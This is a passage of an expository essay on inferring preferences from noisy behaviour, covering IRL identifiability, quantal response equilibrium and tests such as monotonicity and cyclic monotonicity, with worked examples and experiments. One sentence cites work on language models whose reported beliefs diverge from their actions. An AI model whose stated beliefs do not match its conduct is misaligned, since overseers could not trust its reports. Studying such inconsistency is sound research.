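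Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for two people who are assumed to have the same reward but different discounts or environments. If the two situations differ enough, then either no reward explains both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. They differ enough when a set of linear equations meets an exact condition, which it typically does if actions lead to sufficiently varied results. If the condition barely holds, small errors in the measured probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward, so two nearly equal discounts make a poor test.

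A fixed deadline can do the same job in a single environment, because people behave differently as the end approaches. This works only if the reward stays the same over time. If it can change from month to month, the model fits any policy again. The environment also matters. Suppose someone always alternates between day shifts and night shifts, whatever else she does. Adding 1 to the reward for every day shift and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for every night shift leaves her behaviour unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices how much she likes one kind compared with the other.

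These tests all assume that β doesn't change between situations and that the researcher knows the discounts. Otherwise a modeller can explain away a failure by saying that the worker was more careless in her last month. The same approach works without a time dimension. A person's choices from several overlapping pairs of options must share one reward, and the cycle-sum test relies on this.

### When the decision procedure is unknown too

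So far we have assumed that the modeller knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that takes a reward and returns behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state and has to infer the planner and reward that produced this behaviour.

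Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour. They also describe three degenerate explanations that fit anyone:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner simply produces what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it perfectly.
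- She gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst action available.

The Boltzmann model has its own version of the third explanation. Choice shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fit rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 with β = 1, but they fit rewards of −1.95, −0.69 and 0 with β = −1 equally well. Modellers assume that β is positive, and choices alone cannot confirm this.

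This ambiguity is worse than the one about the worker's jobs because watching the person in more environments may not remove it. Someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants will do so everywhere. An experimenter who pays participants can reject this explanation only by assuming that they want the money. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a system that acts on the inferred reward. They show that, without assumptions about the planner, some possible reward makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss, whatever the system does.

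Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a preference for simple theories does not rule out these degenerate explanations, absurd as they may seem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and reward that fit the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to run the planner and print that behaviour, and a few more to turn the behaviour into one of the degenerate explanations. The degenerate explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one that fits. Likewise, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds very little code to any explanation, including the true one.

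This part of the argument is sound, but it depends on what counts as "very little". Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some contrived languages the true explanation would be by far the shortest. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which short programs can do the conversions. Even then, a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of code. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, the original explanation starts out about a thousand times more probable than the reversed one. The argument does establish that data can never change those odds, because both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

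They also conjecture that the explanation we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three informal arguments. First, a reasonable explanation must include a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them. Third, no one has found a simple procedure for separating what people want from the mistakes they make. I find the first argument the most persuasive. The third is weaker because a simple procedure can still be very hard to find.

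Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so their result doesn't rule out inferring preferences. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, since it fixes the planner in advance. Another approach is to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

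### Which mistakes leave the inferred reward usable

Suppose someone says she wants to give up smoking but accepts a cigarette 90% of the time. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model fits this exactly if the reward for smoking is 2.20 higher than the reward for abstaining. If her true reward matches what she says she wants, the model has the sign of this difference wrong. The exact fit can't reveal the error, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

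In their first paper on the subject, Skalse and Abate asked how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In their setup, the person follows one rule, while the researcher assumes another and finds a reward that fits the person's choices perfectly. They judged the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

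The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard. It recovers the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action with positive probability and the best actions most often. The noise can otherwise have any form. Suppose three options have true rewards of 3, 1 and 2, and a person chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The inferred rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 put the best option first, which is enough for a system that can always choose it. If the best option is unavailable, the system will choose the worst of the three. The smoker doesn't meet the condition, because the action she takes most often is not the best one.

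By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to only one kind of misspecification, a wrong value of β. The true β can depend on the person's reward, but it has to be the same in every state. Suppose someone faces two kinds of decision equally often. The better option's reward is higher by 1.5 in the first and by 1 in the second, and her β is 1 in the first but 2 in the second because she takes more care. Her log odds of choosing the better option are then 1.5 and 2. A researcher who assumes that β is 1 throughout will infer that a mistake loses more reward in the second decision, when it actually loses less. The Boltzmann model is still much more robust than the assumption that people choose perfectly, which tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

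Neither standard is met when the discount or the model of what actions lead to is wrong, except in special cases such as a reward attached to a single event. Skalse and Abate first thought that a nearly correct discount would "presumably" give a nearly correct reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in the discount or in the model of what actions lead to, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

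The worker's jobs show how this can happen. If we add 1,000 instead of 10 to the Q-values in job B, the rewards become −900 for moving to B, 100 a month for staying there, and 997.80 for leaving. They still reproduce her behaviour exactly at a discount of 0.9. But if her discount is really 0.89, the best policy under these rewards is to stay in A and leave B, the opposite of what she usually does. The large numbers cancel only at 0.9. At 0.89 they leave a penalty of 10 each time she chooses B, which outweighs the preferences of 0.85 and 2.20 that her choices revealed.

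Two people who pick the first of two options 50.1% and 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the model assigns them opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a roughly correct ranking when the observed policy changes, however slightly.

These are worst cases, and some matter less than they seem to. If β is known, the person who is almost evenly split loses very little when a system misjudges which option she prefers. The original investment reward, with 10 rather than 1,000, still leads to the right jobs at a discount of 0.89. A researcher who could rule out rewards in the hundreds would avoid the reversal in the example. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, but the true reward has to be among those that remain. They also report that in Chan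 and colleagues' experiments with many models of human bias, wrong models produced large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

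## Restrictions on the noise within one choice situation

When an experimenter sets the payoffs, a mild restriction on the noise is enough to make the noisy-rational model testable, even in a single game. Goeree and colleagues proposed such a restriction in 2005, in reply to the theorem that unrestricted errors fit anything. Instead of describing the errors, they described the response function, the rule that turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into choice probabilities. They call a response function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

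1. Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
2. Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly as the payoffs change.
3. Responsiveness: if the payoff of one action rises and the other payoffs stay the same, the probability of that action rises.
4. Monotonicity: an action with a higher payoff has a higher probability than an action with a lower one.

A QRE is regular if every player's response function is regular. This use of "regular" is unrelated to regularity across choice sets, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

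Within one game, monotonicity is the only axiom that data can falsify. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) describes interiority and continuity as technical axioms that no data could falsify. Responsiveness is a substantial claim about people, but testing it requires a change in payoffs, and a single game shows only one point on each player's response function.

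Any choice probabilities in the same order as the payoffs are consistent with all four axioms. Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a person chooses them 19%, 21% and 60% of the time, which no value of β can fit. A smooth, positive, rising curve can have heights of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.60 at those payoffs. If each option's probability is the curve's height at its payoff divided by the sum of the three heights, the response function is regular and reproduces the shares exactly. The earlier shares of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 violate monotonicity, but an immeasurably small lead for the second option over the first would satisfy it.

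Monotonicity is still quite restrictive when there are many options. The shares of K options can be ordered in K! ways, and each order takes up an equal part of the space of possible shares. If the options all differ in value, monotonicity allows only one order, or 1/K! of the space. That is a half for two options, a sixth for three and 1/120 for five.

### Errors that produce monotone choices

A researcher who prefers to model the errors directly can get monotone choices by assuming that the errors are exchangeable, as Goeree and colleagues proved. Errors are exchangeable if swapping them among the options doesn't change their joint distribution. I.i.d. errors are exchangeable, and so are correlated normal errors with equal means, variances and correlations.

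To see why, suppose A is worth more than B, and consider any draw of the errors for which B wins. If the errors of A and B are exchanged, A has the error that made B win plus a higher payoff, so A wins. Every draw for which B wins is therefore matched by an equally likely draw for which A wins. For some other draws, A wins both before and after the exchange, so A wins more often overall.

Monotonicity can hold without exchangeability. With two options, independent normal errors of unequal variance preserve monotonicity, because the difference between the errors is still symmetric around zero. With three options they can violate it, as in the earlier restaurant example, where the person picks the worst option far more often than the middle one.

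Similar options can cause the same problem. Nested logit, a model economists often use, gives similar options correlated errors, and Haile and colleagues point out that it can violate monotonicity. For example, someone might choose between a concert worth 1 and two screenings of the same film worth 1.1 each. Her mood affects both screenings almost equally, so in effect she first chooses between film and concert. With β at 1, she goes to the concert about 47% of the time and to each screening about 26% of the time, even though each screening is worth more than the concert. Her errors are not unusual, so monotonicity is a stronger assumption than it looks when some options resemble each other.

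Exchangeability also fails if people favour an action because of where it appears, as Hoelzemann and colleagues found with the action at the top of the screen. Experimenters can remove that bias from pooled data by shuffling the positions for each participant.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

Goeree and colleagues show how much the axioms rule out with a game for two players, Row and Column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff:

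| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let q be the probability that Row chooses Up, and p the probability that Column chooses Left. Up is worth (X + 1)p − 1 to Row and Down is worth 1 − 2p, so Up is better when p exceeds 2/(X + 3). Left is worth 1 − 2q to Column and Right is worth 2q − 1, so Left is better when q is below 1/2.

Suppose X is greater than 1, which puts 2/(X + 3) below 1/2. If Row chose Up less than half the time, Left would be better for Column, and by monotonicity p would exceed 1/2. But then Up would be better for Row, who would have to choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. So q is at least 1/2. It follows that p is at most 1/2, because Left is not the better action, and at least 2/(X + 3), because Up is not the worse one. The permitted outcomes form a rectangle with this area:

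1/2 × [1/2 − 2/(X + 3)] = (X − 1)/(4X + 12)

If X is 9, p must lie between 1/6 and 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 1. This region has an area of 1/6, so five-sixths of all possible outcomes are inconsistent with every regular QRE. The area approaches 1/4 as X grows. At X = 1, the region shrinks to a single point where both players choose each action half the time.

In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Up exactly half the time whatever X is, because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent. In a regular QRE, Row's own payoff affects Row's choices, so Row chooses Up more often than Down if X is above 1 and less often if X is below 1. For X = 0, the permitted rectangle has q below 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 2/3. It touches the rectangle for X = 9 only at one corner.

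This follows from monotonicity alone, even if the noise differs between the two versions of the game. If the response functions stay the same as X changes (a form of invariance), responsiveness implies that q rises steadily with X and p falls. If X rose and p did not fall, Up would become more attractive and q would rise. Left would then become less attractive and p would fall, which is a contradiction. So p must fall, and because Column responds only to Row's behaviour, q must rise.

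Goeree and colleagues list four experiments, published between 1995 and 2003, in which people showed this own-payoff effect. The results count against Nash equilibrium, but they are weaker evidence for noisy equilibrium play. People drawn to the largest number in the table would also choose Up more often when X is 9.

Assuming i.i.d. errors, or even the logit formula, adds no restriction in this game if each player can have a separate β. Suppose Row chooses Up 90% of the time and Column chooses Left 40% of the time. Up is then better for Row by 2.8, which fits a β of 0.78, and Right is better for Column by 1.6, which fits a β of 0.25. Goeree and colleagues show that a β for each player can be found in the same way for every point inside the rectangle.

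Requiring one β for both players is much more restrictive, because it reduces the rectangle to a curve from the point where both players choose at random to the Nash equilibrium. The curve passes through the point p = 1/4, q = 3/4, where each player's better action has an expected payoff 1 higher than the other action and β is ln 3, or about 1.10. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that a single β did not fit people's choices in games of this type, and that they proposed a separate one for each player.

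Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetric QRE is a compromise between the rectangle and the curve. It adds three assumptions to the four axioms: all players share one response function, the function depends only on differences in payoff, and it ignores the names of the actions. For games with two actions per player, Friedman and Mauersberger proved that a regular QRE is also symmetric exactly when players with a larger gap in expected payoff between their two actions choose the better one more often.

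Suppose X is 9, Row chooses Up 55% of the time and Column chooses Left 40% of the time. Row has 2.8 at stake and picks the better action 55% of the time, but Column has only 0.2 at stake and picks the better action 60% of the time. These choice rates are a regular QRE but not a symmetric one. Ruling out all such cases reduces the permitted area from 1/6 to 7/72, or just under 10%.

A shared response function is a reasonable assumption when the experimenter assigns people to roles at random, even if some people are noisier than others. Friedman and Mauersberger applied a model with this assumption to data from two earlier studies of matching pennies. It did nearly as well as regular QRE, although its predictions are narrower. In some games one role seemed noisier than the other. They suspect that the decision in that role was more complex, a difference the model does not allow for.

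### How much the logit formula adds

With three or more actions, the value of assuming logit depends heavily on the game. Haile and colleagues illustrate the weak case with the game from McKelvey and Palfrey in which one action is obviously dangerous. The first player's payoffs are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second player loses whatever the first player wins, and faces the same problem with B2 in the role of A1 and B1 in the role of A2. When both players have the same β, the logit QRE gives these probabilities for the first player:

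| β | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Apart from keeping A2 rare, the logit formula requires little more than that A3 stays ahead of A1, and exchangeable errors already imply that.

Velez and Brown's example shows how much logit can rule out. Options worth 0, 1 and 3 are chosen 3%, 35% and 62% of the time. Under logit, the odds of choosing the best option over the middle one must be the square of the odds of choosing the middle one over the worst, because the difference in payoff is twice as large. The middle option is chosen about 12 times as often as the worst, so the best should be chosen about 136 times as often as the middle one, but it is chosen less than twice as often.

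Velez and Brown use an imaginary die to show why no exchangeable errors can give the middle option more than a one-third chance of being chosen. The three errors are 0, x and y, with y the largest. Each face of a fair six-sided die stands for one of the six ways to assign these errors to the options. The middle option can't win on the three faces where the best option's error is larger than its own. It can win on the face that gives it y and gives the best option 0. Of the remaining two faces, one requires y to exceed x by less than 1, and the other requires y to exceed x by more than 2. These conditions can't both hold, so the middle option wins on at most two of the six faces.

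In this example, exchangeability therefore excludes a third of the outcomes that monotonicity allows. It is less clear whether people ever behave in the excluded way. Velez and Brown argue that they could, because the three actions in the game behind the example are nearly equivalent when the other player rarely makes a mistake, so there is little reason to choose carefully. They mention auction experiments with a similar structure, in which people followed the best strategy less than 30% of the time. These experiments are good evidence of carelessness, but they don't show that people choose the middle of three options more than a third of the time.

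Regular QRE avoids the problem because it doesn't require the response function to come from additive errors. A smooth rising curve through 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62 at payoffs of 0, 1 and 3 gives a regular response function that fits exactly.

### Predicting a set of outcomes

Only the order of the choice probabilities matters in a single game, so researchers can test that order without choosing a response function or estimating β. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019) define an equilibrium as any pattern of play in which each player's choice probabilities have the same order as the expected payoffs. These equilibria include every QRE with monotone responses. Their share of all possible outcomes shrinks factorially as the number of actions grows, because whatever the other players do, only one of the K! orders for a player with K actions matches the order of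 that player's expected payoffs.

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) impose the same condition on choices but drop the assumption that beliefs are correct. Players can be wrong about how the others will play, as long as they rank their own actions by value in the same order as they would with correct beliefs. For two players with three actions each, a single M equilibrium covers at most 1/36 of the possible outcomes.

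A game can have several M equilibria, and together they can cover much more. In one of Goeree and Louis's examples, each of two players can take a safe action worth 2, or a risky one worth 4 if the other player also takes it and 1 otherwise. Monotonicity allows both players to choose the safe action at least two-thirds of the time, or both to choose it at most half the time. These two regions cover 36% of all outcomes, so a result inside them is only weak support for the theory.

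*S Equilibrium* raises a related objection, that monotonicity is too weak a restriction for easy choices. If one action pays $10 and another pays nothing, monotonicity allows any probability above one half of choosing the first, even though nearly everyone would choose it.

The same paper also has games in which monotonicity rules out choices that people actually make. One is the game mentioned earlier, in which no regular QRE could match participants' choices. They chose action B 88% of the time and R and Y 6% each, even though Y is worth exactly as much as B against opponents who play that way.

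*S Equilibrium* attributes the failure to the assumption of correct beliefs. On average, participants expected others to choose B only 52% of the time, and B is the best reply to that belief. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the average belief makes B better than Y by only 0.4 points (81.6 against 81.2). That belief also makes Y better than R by about 12 points, yet people chose Y and R equally often. Some participants may have held much stronger beliefs than the average.

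In another of the paper's games, also with actions R, B and Y, the payoffs form a cycle. B is better than R if B is more popular than Y, Y is better than B if Y is more popular than R, and R is better than Y if R is more popular than B. The only monotone outcome is for people to choose each action a third of the time. Participants chose R 14% of the time, B 38% and Y 48%. Y was the best action and the most popular. B was worth slightly less than R, but participants chose it almost three times as often.

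*S Equilibrium* therefore proposes a looser condition on the order: the best action must be the most popular, but inferior actions can come in any order. It also limits how popular an inferior action can be relative to the best one, so that the predictions don't become too broad. When the limit was set so that the predictions covered 5% of the possible outcomes, they captured 58% of the observed choices.

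Other experiments suggest wrong beliefs are common. Goeree and Louis ran five versions of matching pennies, and people's stated beliefs did not match actual choices in any of them. Friedman (2019) found that people in different roles had qualitatively different biases in their beliefs, even though everyone observed and played the same games. A violation of monotonicity in a game may therefore reflect wrong beliefs rather than a failure of the noisy-choice model. A person choosing alone between known payoffs has no opponents to misjudge, so a violation there would be harder to explain away.

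Some evidence also supports monotonicity. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, use a slightly weaker condition, which requires a more popular action to have a higher expected payoff but allows actions with different expected payoffs to be equally popular. They report that behaviour in their experiment on dissolving business partnerships supported this weaker condition.

### Monotonicity when the reward is unknown

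All these tests depend on knowing the rewards. If a researcher can assign the rewards freely, monotonicity rules out nothing in a single choice situation, because the researcher can give the highest reward to the option chosen most often, the next highest to the option chosen second most often, and so on. For someone who chooses three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 satisfy monotonicity, and so do rewards of 100, 2 and 1.

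Stronger assumptions about the noise don't make the model testable. The logit formula fits any positive choice shares when the rewards can take any values, and Haile and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Steven Berry that the same is true of any given joint distribution of the noise terms.

If monotonicity holds, a researcher can still infer the complete order of the rewards from choice frequencies, though not the distances between them. However, the smoker who wants to quit but usually accepts a cigarette would violate monotonicity, and her choice frequencies would not reveal the violation.

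Partial knowledge of the rewards is enough to make the model testable. If a researcher knows only that one particular option out of three is better than another, monotonicity rules out half of all possible choice shares.

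## Tests that change the payoffs and hold the noise fixed

Monotonicity and similar restrictions limit the noise within one choice situation. A researcher can instead leave the shape of the noise unspecified, observe the same people at two or more sets of payoffs, and assume invariance, which means that the joint distribution of the errors is the same at every set. Haile and colleagues consider such comparisons across games the most promising way to test QRE.

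### What invariance assumes

Under invariance, the errors can still be larger for some actions than for others. They can also favour one action on average, as when a person habitually picks whatever is at the top of the screen, or depend on each other, as when a mood affects the appeal of two film screenings alike.

Suppose a person chooses option A 90% of the time although option B is worth 1 more. Some strange distribution of errors can explain this. If B's payoff then falls by 3 and the distribution of errors stays fixed, any errors that led her to choose A before would still do so, so she must now choose A at least 90% of the time. If she chooses it only 80% of the time, no single distribution of errors can explain both results. A fixed distribution also implies that adding 5 to every payoff doesn't change how often she chooses each option.

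Economists who study consumers often assume invariance. This is a strong assumption, since larger payoffs may well come with larger errors. Suppose someone picks the better option 73% of the time when the two are worth 1 and 2, but only 55% of the time when they are worth 101 and 104, because she judges large amounts less precisely. The gap has grown from 1 to 3, so under invariance she should choose the better option at least as often as before. Her choices refute the model with invariance, even though she is maximising a reward with random error in both cases.

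Haile and colleagues cite evidence that the noise changes with the payoffs. In 2002 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested and rejected the hypothesis that one error distribution fitted all the versions of their experiment. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a single distribution predicted poorly across different games, and suggested that the noise depends on the scale of the payoffs. However, part of the appeal of QRE is that people make mistakes less often when they have more to lose, and that would no longer hold if the errors grew in proportion to the stakes.

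Assuming only that a player's noise stays the same when the *other* players' payoffs change is weaker and avoids some of the difficulty. If an experimenter alters Column's payoffs, Column behaves differently, which changes the average payoff of each of Row's actions. Row's own payoff table stays the same, so there is less reason to expect Row's noise to change. If Row has two actions and the assumption holds, Row must choose an action at least as often when its average advantage over the other grows.

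### The rank-cumulative test

With three or more actions, invariance restricts the shares of groups of actions as well as single ones. Suppose a person chooses three actions 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. The actions' payoffs then rise by 3, 1 and 0, and their shares become 35%, 30% and 35%. The first action's share rises, as it should, because its payoff rose the most. But the combined share of the first two actions falls from 70% to 65% even though both gained on the third, which is impossible under any fixed distribution of errors.

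If the first or second action was chosen under a given draw of the errors before the change, it still beats the third under that draw afterward, because its payoff has risen relative to the third's. The other of the two may now beat it, but the choice is still one of the first two. Their combined share therefore can't fall.

The same argument works for any number of actions. If the actions are listed by how much their payoffs rose, from most to least, the combined share of the first k actions must stay the same or rise for every k. Haile and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 2 and call these running totals rank-cumulative probabilities. The theorem implies that when only one payoff rises, that action's share can't fall, which is close to the responsiveness axiom of regular QRE.

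In the example, the test requires the first action's share to be at least 30% and the third's to be at most 30%. Those two conditions rule out about two-thirds of all possible new shares, without any assumption about the shape of the noise.

The test needs only the order of the payoff changes, not their sizes. In a game, the experimenter also doesn't have to predict how opponents will react to the new payoffs, because each action's expected payoff can be calculated from the opponents' observed choices. But their reactions make the test harder to design, since raising one of an action's entries in the payoff table can lead opponents to respond in a way that lowers the action's expected payoff.

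### Cyclic monotonicity

The rank-cumulative test compares two games at a time. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that can also detect inconsistencies across a loop of three or more games. It starts from the average value of the best option once errors are included:

φ(u) = the expected value of max over j of [u(j) + ε(j)]

Here u(j) is the payoff of action j. If u(j) rises by a tiny amount, the maximum rises by the same amount in the draws where j is the best option and doesn't change in nearly all the others. The average maximum therefore rises by that amount times the probability that j is best. So the slope of φ with respect to each payoff is the probability of choosing that action, and the gradient of φ, which lists these slopes, is the list of choice probabilities.

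In the Boltzmann model with β at 1, for example, φ is ln Σ exp(u(j)), apart from a constant. With payoffs of 0 and 1, φ is 1.313. Raising the second payoff to 1.1 increases φ by 0.074 to 1.387, which is 74% of the 0.1 added. This percentage lies between the probabilities of choosing the second option before the change (73%) and after it (75%).

The function φ is also convex, which means that it curves upwards and never lies below its tangents. *Estimating Semi-parametric Panel Multinomial Choice Models using Cyclic Monotonicity* (2016) gives a short proof: for any fixed errors, the maximum of several rising lines is convex, and an average of convex functions is convex too. If p is the list of choice probabilities at payoffs u, the tangent at u gives, for any other payoffs u′,

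φ(u′) ≥ φ(u) + Σⱼ p(j)[u′(j) − u(j)]

Now take a loop of games that returns to its start, write this inequality for each step, and add them up. Every value of φ appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the cyclic monotonicity condition:

Σₘ Σⱼ pₘ(j)[uₘ₊₁(j) − uₘ(j)] ≤ 0

In words, if we take the shares from each game and apply them to the next game in the loop, the total expected payoff can't rise. This result needs invariance because φ depends on the error distribution. If that distribution differed between games, each game would have its own φ and the terms would not cancel.

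These choices in three games pass every rank-cumulative test but violate cyclic monotonicity:

| Game | Payoffs of the three actions | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| B | 3, 0, 2 | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| C | 3, 1, 0 | 30%, 40%, 30% |

With each game's own shares, the expected payoffs in A, B and C are 0, 1.8 and 1.3, for a total of 3.1. Using A's shares in B, B's in C and C's in A would give 1.7, 1.5 and 0, for a total of 3.2. Because the second total is higher, no fixed distribution of errors can explain the choices.

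With only two actions, checking longer loops adds no further restriction, and the test is just whether an action's share never falls when its advantage grows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) contains a similar simplification for the beliefs that language models report. If the payoffs of actions depend on whether some event happens, cyclic monotonicity requires only that when a model reports a higher probability of the event, it does not shift, on average, towards actions that gain less from it.

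Cyclic monotonicity is not always the stricter test. With two games, choices can satisfy it and still fail the rank-cumulative condition, although Melo and colleagues state otherwise. In the earlier example, the payoffs rose by 3, 1 and 0, and the shares changed by +5, −10 and +5 percentage points. Multiplying each payoff change by its share change and adding the results gives 0.15 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.05. This sum is positive, as cyclic monotonicity requires, but the choices fail the rank-cumulative test.

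The two conditions differ because cyclic monotonicity also holds for people who don't make random errors. In a perturbed utility model, a person picks her own choice probabilities to maximise expected payoff minus a convex cost, which she might do because she likes variety. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) notes that this class of models includes random-error models as well as a preference for randomising. The class also allows two actions to be complements, so that a higher payoff for one makes the other more likely to be chosen, which can't happen with random errors. A violation of cyclic monotonicity therefore refutes the noisy-rational model with invariance, but choices that satisfy it may still be inconsistent with that model.

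### Four card games

Melo and colleagues applied their test to 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played four versions of a game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose card 1, card 2 or a joker. In the first version, Row gets 30 points if one player chooses card 1 and the other card 2, or if both choose the joker, and 10 points otherwise. Column gets 10 points when Row gets 30, and 30 otherwise. The other versions raise some of Row's payoffs, such as the payoff for two jokers from 30 to 55, and leave Column's unchanged.

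Four games give 20 different loops, of which six contain two games, eight contain three and six contain four. Each loop gives one inequality for Row and one for Column, or 40 in total. The test statistic is the sum of the squared violations, each measured in standard errors. It was 68.2 for the pooled data, above the 5% critical value of 30.0, so the test rejected the model.

All the violations came from Row. Row's inequalities alone gave the same statistic of 68.2, and Column's gave zero. The choice frequencies show the problem clearly in the fourth game, which raised Row's payoff from 10 to 20 when both players chose card 1. These are Row's expected payoffs against Column's actual play, followed by Row's choice shares:

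| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 16.2 (27%) | 16.5 (35%) | 17.3 (38%) |
| Fourth game | 17.8 (47%) | 19.7 (22%) | 17.3 (31%) |

The higher payoff seems to have drawn Row players to card 1. Card 1 made up 49% of Column players' choices in this game, which made card 2 the best reply for Row. Card 2's expected payoff therefore rose more than that of any other action, but its share of Row players' choices fell from 35% to 22%. That violates both the rank-cumulative condition and cyclic monotonicity.

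Melo and colleagues suggest that Row players respond to changes in their own payoffs without working out how Column will respond. The difference between the Row and Column results could also reflect a failure of invariance. Column's payoffs were identical in all four games, so the Column test requires only the weaker assumption that a player's noise doesn't depend on the other player's payoffs. The Row test requires the assumption that Row's noise stays the same when Row's own payoffs change. The pooled data can't be used to determine whether that assumption failed or Row players misjudged their opponents.

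The pooled test also treats everyone as having the same errors in both roles, so Melo and colleagues repeated it for each person. They rejected the model for 29 of the 96 students at the 5% level, and for 41 at the 20% level. These tests need an estimate of what each person expected opponents to do. The main version used the person's own choices in the opposite role, since everyone played both. The other two used the actual choices of the opponents that person met, or the person's stated beliefs. The choice of estimate made a large difference for Row:

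| Assumed expectations | Rejected as Row, 5% level | Rejected as Column, 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Own play in the other role | 20 of 96 | 18 of 96 |
| Opponents' actual play | 7 of 96 | 16 of 96 |
| Stated beliefs | 5 of 59 | 10 of 61 |

The stated beliefs may be unreliable because the students earned nothing for reporting them accurately. The individual tests also no longer test equilibrium, only whether one person responds sensibly to given expectations.

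Besides invariance, the test assumes that utility is proportional to money and that people play only one equilibrium in each game. Melo and colleagues found that allowing for risk aversion made little difference to the results, probably because the payoffs were fairly similar across games. They also proved that each game has only one regular QRE for any given response functions. Students met a new random opponent each round, which made it hard to coordinate on switching between equilibria.

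### When the utility function is unknown too

Hoelzemann and colleagues designed a test that doesn't assume a utility function. They used a version of matching pennies in which one player has these payoffs in euros:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | m | 8 |
| Bottom | 8 | 16 |

Let q be the probability that the opponent plays Left, and let u be the player's unknown utility for money. The advantage of Top over Bottom is

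q[u(m) − u(8)] − (1 − q)[u(16) − u(8)]

If m stays fixed, this is a straight line in q, whatever the utility function is. The experimenter can vary q by changing the opponent's payoffs. As q varies, the player's choices reveal the shape of the error distribution, up to its location and scale.

Repeating this with another value of m gives a second tracing, and the two must agree if invariance holds. Suppose that when m is 16, a player chooses Top 35%, 55% and 70% of the time when q is 0.30, 0.60 and 0.75 respectively. Under invariance, each share always corresponds to the same advantage in utility. At q = 0 the advantage is −[u(16) − u(8)] for every m, so the lines plotting advantage against q start at the same point and differ only in slope. If m rises to 24, the values of q that produce the same three shares must therefore shrink in the same proportion, for example to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50.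 If the middle value were 0.45 instead, no combination of utility function and error distribution could fit the choices.

An earlier test, proposed by Erhao Xie in 2022, used only the spacing of the three values of q. Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that it would miss a player who always underestimates q by 20 percentage points, because shifting all the values equally doesn't change their spacing. In this game, the proportions would still reveal the underestimate.

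The design can also reveal a bias towards one action. When m is 16 and q is one half, Top and Bottom both offer an equal chance of 8 or 16 euros, so they have the same expected utility for anyone. A player who chooses Top more than half the time at that point favours it for some reason other than money.

In December 2022 Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 students in Vienna. Each student kept the same role for 200 games against changing opponents. The payoff m and the opponent's corresponding payoff varied independently between 10 and 48 euros in steps of 2. Each student was paid for one game chosen at random, so the stakes in that game were much larger than in Irvine, where the highest payoff of 55 points was worth about 50 cents.

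To test the model, they estimated the utility function and the error distribution together, then checked whether the choices at intermediate payoffs required an extra bias term that QRE doesn't allow. They did this for everyone together and for each student separately:

| Assumptions | Test statistic, all students | Students for whom they rejected noisy responses |
|---|---|---|
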